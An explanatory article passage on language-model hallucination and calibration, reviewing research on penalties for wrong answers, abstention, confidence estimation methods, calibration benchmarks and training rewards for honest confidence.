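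Kang and colleagues showed that such incentives work in reinforcement learning. In their multiple-choice experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained more often if abstaining scored 0. A blind guess among four options scores $2 \times \tfrac14 - 3 \times \tfrac34 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

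A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the result can depend on the grading. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that its designers chose to be hard for earlier models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

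o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it states almost four times as many falsehoods. It scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.08 points. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy does not mean that it can recall less. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining would earn no points, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

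In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks in subjects such as graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help with the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair one that may contain hallucinations, so an honest refusal can score below a partly invented answer.

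### Telling a model the penalty

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and researchers had already used them to grade language models. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in the question. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalty, so a model cannot apply it unless the penalty is given.

In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models of the time, using SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice and judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Their scores imply the following approximate results when the question did not mention a scoring rule.

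| Model | Right and wrong, ordinary answers | Right and wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 28% | 61% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 44% | 42% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 47% | 36% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 30% | 34% and 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raises the scores of all four models once each wrong answer loses slightly more than half a point.

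Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, with thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. Stating the rule improved scores even without the check. With a penalty of 1, for example, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The check now improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, abstaining has no benefit, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

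At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means more than one wrong answer for every three right ones, so fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, even though it had been told to answer only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. Each model adjusted its behaviour in the right direction, but not far enough.

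This measures overconfidence without stated probabilities, because it depends only on when a model answers. It applies to one set of deliberately hard questions, and error rates in ordinary use may be much lower.

### How much grading explains

Kalai and colleagues claim that benchmarks encourage guessing indirectly, because developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, and so keep the versions that guess. A benchmark only measures a model after training, and on OpenAI's web page about the research, they agree that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

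The evidence for this is indirect. The consistency-check experiment shows that accuracy would favour the wrong version, but not how often developers choose by accuracy. Some decisions have gone against accuracy. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini although it abstained on most of SimpleQA and got fewer answers right than o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, during years when most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The evidence about rewards during training is stronger. When Kang and colleagues changed the reward for "I don't know", the model's behaviour changed. Leaderboards may have a similar influence, but these experiments don't isolate it.

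A search engine can supply many of the facts a model lacks, but whenever a search finds no answer, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

Another objection is that a high penalty for wrong answers can make a useless model that always says "I don't know" score best, as it would have in the SimpleQA test at a penalty of 3. How often a model should refuse depends on how much harm an error does. The "I don't know" training of Gekhman and colleagues left more than 40% of the questions unanswered, but it is an improvement if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points. The right penalty may be lower than that for someone who wants ideas to check, and it is far higher for someone who asks how many people a lift can carry.

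Stating the penalty for a wrong answer lets a single model guess in one setting and abstain in another, so the same penalty doesn't have to apply to everybody. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely give a confidence threshold, so a model has to infer the stakes from the context. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining also leave out replies such as "I would guess 12 March", which may be the most useful kind.

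Their survey describes leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, and some reporting has moved in the direction they want. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists calibration error next to accuracy. This is of limited help, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Guessing with less than 50% confidence therefore lowers a model's expected score, but the model can still gain by stating as fact something it considers only 60% likely.

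## Whether language models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain at the right times only if some signal distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones before anyone checks them. Researchers look for this signal in the probabilities the model gives its answers, in what it writes about them, in how much its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and in the network's internal activity.

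### Ways to read a model's confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" with five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The correct answer is Jefferson.

If a question has lettered options, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the letter it chooses, for example 60% for the letter for Jefferson. Without options, the model divides that probability among different wordings of the same answer, so the probability of any one wording is lower than its confidence in the answer.

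P(True) avoids this problem. The researcher shows the model the question again with one proposed answer, such as James Monroe, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues found that the method worked better when the prompt also listed the other sampled answers.

We can also ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, including those whose developers do not reveal the model's probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and models tend to state higher confidence in answers presented as their own.

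Agreement between repeated answers requires no such question. Jefferson makes up two of the five samples, which gives a confidence of 40%. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed into a detector of made-up answers, measures how spread out the answers are. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares $p_g$:

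$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g = -0.4\log_2 0.4 - 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}.$$

The result would be zero if all five answers agreed. If one of the Jefferson answers had been "It was Jefferson", a method that treats every wording as a separate answer would have given 2.32 bits, as if all five disagreed.

Finally, a researcher can train a small add-on, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained a probe together with the whole network to make this prediction before the model answered. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

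Farquhar and colleagues compared several of these methods on five sets of questions and six models. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time. The figure was about 69% for entropy over wordings, 70% for P(True) and 69% for a probe. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

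Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method can also raise false alarms, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service began. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

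### The claim that models mostly know what they know

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and calibration generally improved with size. But changing the format by replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

They also tested whether P(IK) carried over to new kinds of task. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that were right. They then tested this model on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on four tasks. Neither version had trained on the school mathematics problems.

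| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

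Training on trivia helped the model separate right from wrong answers on every new task, but its probabilities were often poorly calibrated. On the last-word task, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. On the school mathematics problems, the model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident.

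P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two models with different pretraining data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about 47% on the questions it alone got right and 41% on those only the other got right, so P(IK) contains a little information about the particular model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes later models that predict whether other models' answers are right, and are at least as well calibrated as those other models are about their own answers.

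### Leading models in 2026

In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

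Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models, the last five in the table, did worse. The table omits seven models with scores between 0.121 and 0.183. The last column gives $a(1-a)$, the score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy $a$.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence were constant |
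|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

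The random guesser is a misleading baseline because it gets a good score by being predictably wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser but better than it would have by always stating 67%, so its confidence helped identify its errors. The percentages stated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored no better than a constant percentage would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, did much worse than a constant. It stated either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer.

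The volunteer's confidence was the most informative compared with a constant confidence level, although one person is a small sample. On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25% confidence but guessed right far more often, so some answers were probably easier to guess than intended.

All these models have newer successors. For the latest ones, the best evidence comes from a test of when models answer and when they abstain. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Their company, Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstaining costs nothing. It also reports a hallucination rate:

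$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore roughly 57%. The lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

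LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the next lowest hallucination rate, 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The rate also differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. If a model answers 10% of questions correctly and 7% wrongly and abstains on the rest, its hallucination rate is about 8%, but 41% of its answers are wrong.

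Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In spring 2026, the highest accuracy was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for Grok 4.20. The October version left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so these figures understate the real improvement. Training on the published questions is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

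### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

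$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The penalty is a Brier score, so the model, like Brier's forecasters, does best by stating $q = p$. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so stating its confidence honestly does not conflict with choosing the most accurate answer.

With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. If log loss replaced the Brier term alongside the reward for correctness, the model could still sometimes get a higher reward this way. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence would get zero.

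Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from most of the examples. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions, including sets on trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | ECE, familiar questions | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
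|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated miscalibration on the familiar questions. It more than halved miscalibration on the others, but their ECE of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar collections, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

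In June 2026, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues refined this approach in *CALIBER* by asking for confidence both before and after the model reasons. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves such a question, so the target is its success rate over several attempts. After reasoning, the target depends on whether this answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the six successes and 0 for the two failures.

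Researchers trained two models only on mathematics problems. They then tested the confidence the models stated after reasoning about questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (the hard factual questions from the previous section).

| Question set | ECE, 7B model: no confidence training | Right answers only | CALIBER | ECE, 30B model: no confidence training | Right answers only | CALIBER |
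|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on every set, while CALIBER improved it on every set, including the unfamiliar ones. On SimpleQA, which remained difficult, the 30B model was right about 5% of the time, but its average confidence was still about 45%, assuming nearly all its miscalibration was overconfidence.

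A model can also have a low ECE and still barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On GPQA, the 7B model was right 38.2% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.246. If it had stated 38.2% confidence in every answer, it would have had a better score, 0.236. The larger model did better than a constant confidence would have on GPQA, and both models did on TriviaQA.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identified a reason for such failures in September 2026. Before any confidence training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually writes, so it has little opportunity to teach the use of low numbers. If the model states value $i$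 with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that value and $J$ is the current average reward. A model that states 30% once in a thousand responses will therefore learn to use it very slowly, however appropriate it is.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but the model became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

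Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 60% of attempts succeed, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. This improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for five training methods. Finlay and colleagues had met a similar problem when the confidence their models stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values, so they trained that confidence separately first. The problem seems to lie mainly in where training starts rather than in the reward.

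### What reasoning does to confidence

When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities it gives the words of its answer are a poor measure of its confidence, because it has usually settled on the answer while reasoning and only has to copy it. Damani and colleagues measured these probabilities in a model that was right 63% of the time and found an ECE of 0.36, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. The probabilities differed little between answers, but they still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

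Results for stated confidence are mixed. Damani and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, sometimes more so after longer reasoning, and that training models to reason often makes them worse at abstaining. But they also cite evidence that models become better calibrated when they reflect on their own uncertainty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 and found Brier scores of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so going from low to standard effort plausibly helped, but the results show no further benefit from high effort.

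The subject of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Damani and colleagues had models write an analysis of their uncertainty after answering. On unfamiliar questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.46 to 0.39 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and from 0.26 to 0.21 for one trained with the Brier term. The change in reward therefore had a larger effect than the analysis. In CALIBER's unfamiliar tests, the 7B model's confidence shifted slightly in the right direction after reasoning, rising by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

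### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Better confidence on unfamiliar questions does not show that a model has learned to recognize its errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudever investigated what models learn from being trained to predict their own accuracy. They trained ten small open-weight models, with a probe attached, to make this prediction before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions came from categories left out of training.

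For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to the right option, which they call its accuracy, and how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured. With $M$ options, they define this output consistency as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is then 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right, but only 1% if it is wrong.

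Before training, the percentages the models stated were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

The average combined two different patterns. On arithmetic, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84). On medical questions, the reverse was true (0.81 for accuracy and 0.94 for consistency). Its predictions there were about right for questions it reliably answered correctly, but far too high for many it reliably got wrong. They never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was often close to zero.

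Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and its training set included easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test covered specialties separate from those in training, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science and medicine, their predictions tracked consistency instead. Predictions from models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every test set, including arithmetic, so arithmetic does not in itself make accuracy easy to track.

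The same pattern appeared for individual questions. Yax and colleagues measured how far each test question was in meaning from the 100 nearest training questions. The farther away a question was, the closer the prediction came to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

The models learned to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later predicted their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but still tracked consistency on the test questions. In effect, they had learned their own record on particular questions, which is of little help with new ones.

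Consistency is still a useful signal, because a model that knows a subject usually gives the same right answer each time. This can explain why confidence training often carries over to new subjects. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025), for example, the training improved models' stated confidence on medical and legal questions that were not part of the training. However, training on single questions did not help models judge which of two questions they were more likely to get right.

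But consistency can't reveal errors that a model makes every time. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in an unfamiliar subject, gives the same answer to each question every time, and gets 80 right. If its confidence depends only on consistency, its confidence must be the same for all 100 answers. If that confidence is 80%, the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but no confidence threshold can separate the 20 errors from the right answers. In another subject, where the training text contains more misconceptions, only 50 of 100 such answers may be right. The model's confidence would still be 80%, which is 30 percentage points too high.

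Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently, since ten samples that all give the same wrong answer have an entropy of zero. Post-training can make these errors more common by turning varied guesses into one answer that the model gives every time.

Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiments do not prove this, since they used small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and the correlations with accuracy and with consistency were often similar. Models do have internal signals of confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that altering a model's internal activity changed the confidence it expressed, while its accuracy stayed largely the same. But those signals reflect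 how certain the model is, and a model can be certain and wrong. To catch consistent errors in a new subject, a developer needs evidence from outside the model, such as labeled answers or a search.

### What counts as an unfamiliar question

In these experiments, Yax and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a question was by its distance from the questions used for confidence training, not from the text on which the models were first trained. A trivia question may therefore count as unfamiliar even if the model has read the answer hundreds of times, and a question about a birthday missing from the original training text can count as familiar.

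For most leading models, outsiders can't check what the original training data contained. *a black box procedure for llm confidence in critical*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2025 Stanford index that found AI companies becoming less open about training data. It also cites research that predicted a model's accuracy from estimates of how much similar text its training data contained. A model's familiarity with a subject can therefore be measured, but only by someone who has the data.

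Without access to the training data, one can call a question unfamiliar when a model's repeated answers to it disagree. But a question that the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to then counts as familiar, so this definition misses the cases where a warning would be most useful.

A safer option is to write questions whose answers cannot be in the training data, such as questions about events after training ended or about invented people. The question about the kiosk in Madrid nearly qualifies, although someone could have photographed the kiosk. Such questions can test whether a model abstains when it has no information, but not how it handles a fact it has read only once or mostly in a false version.
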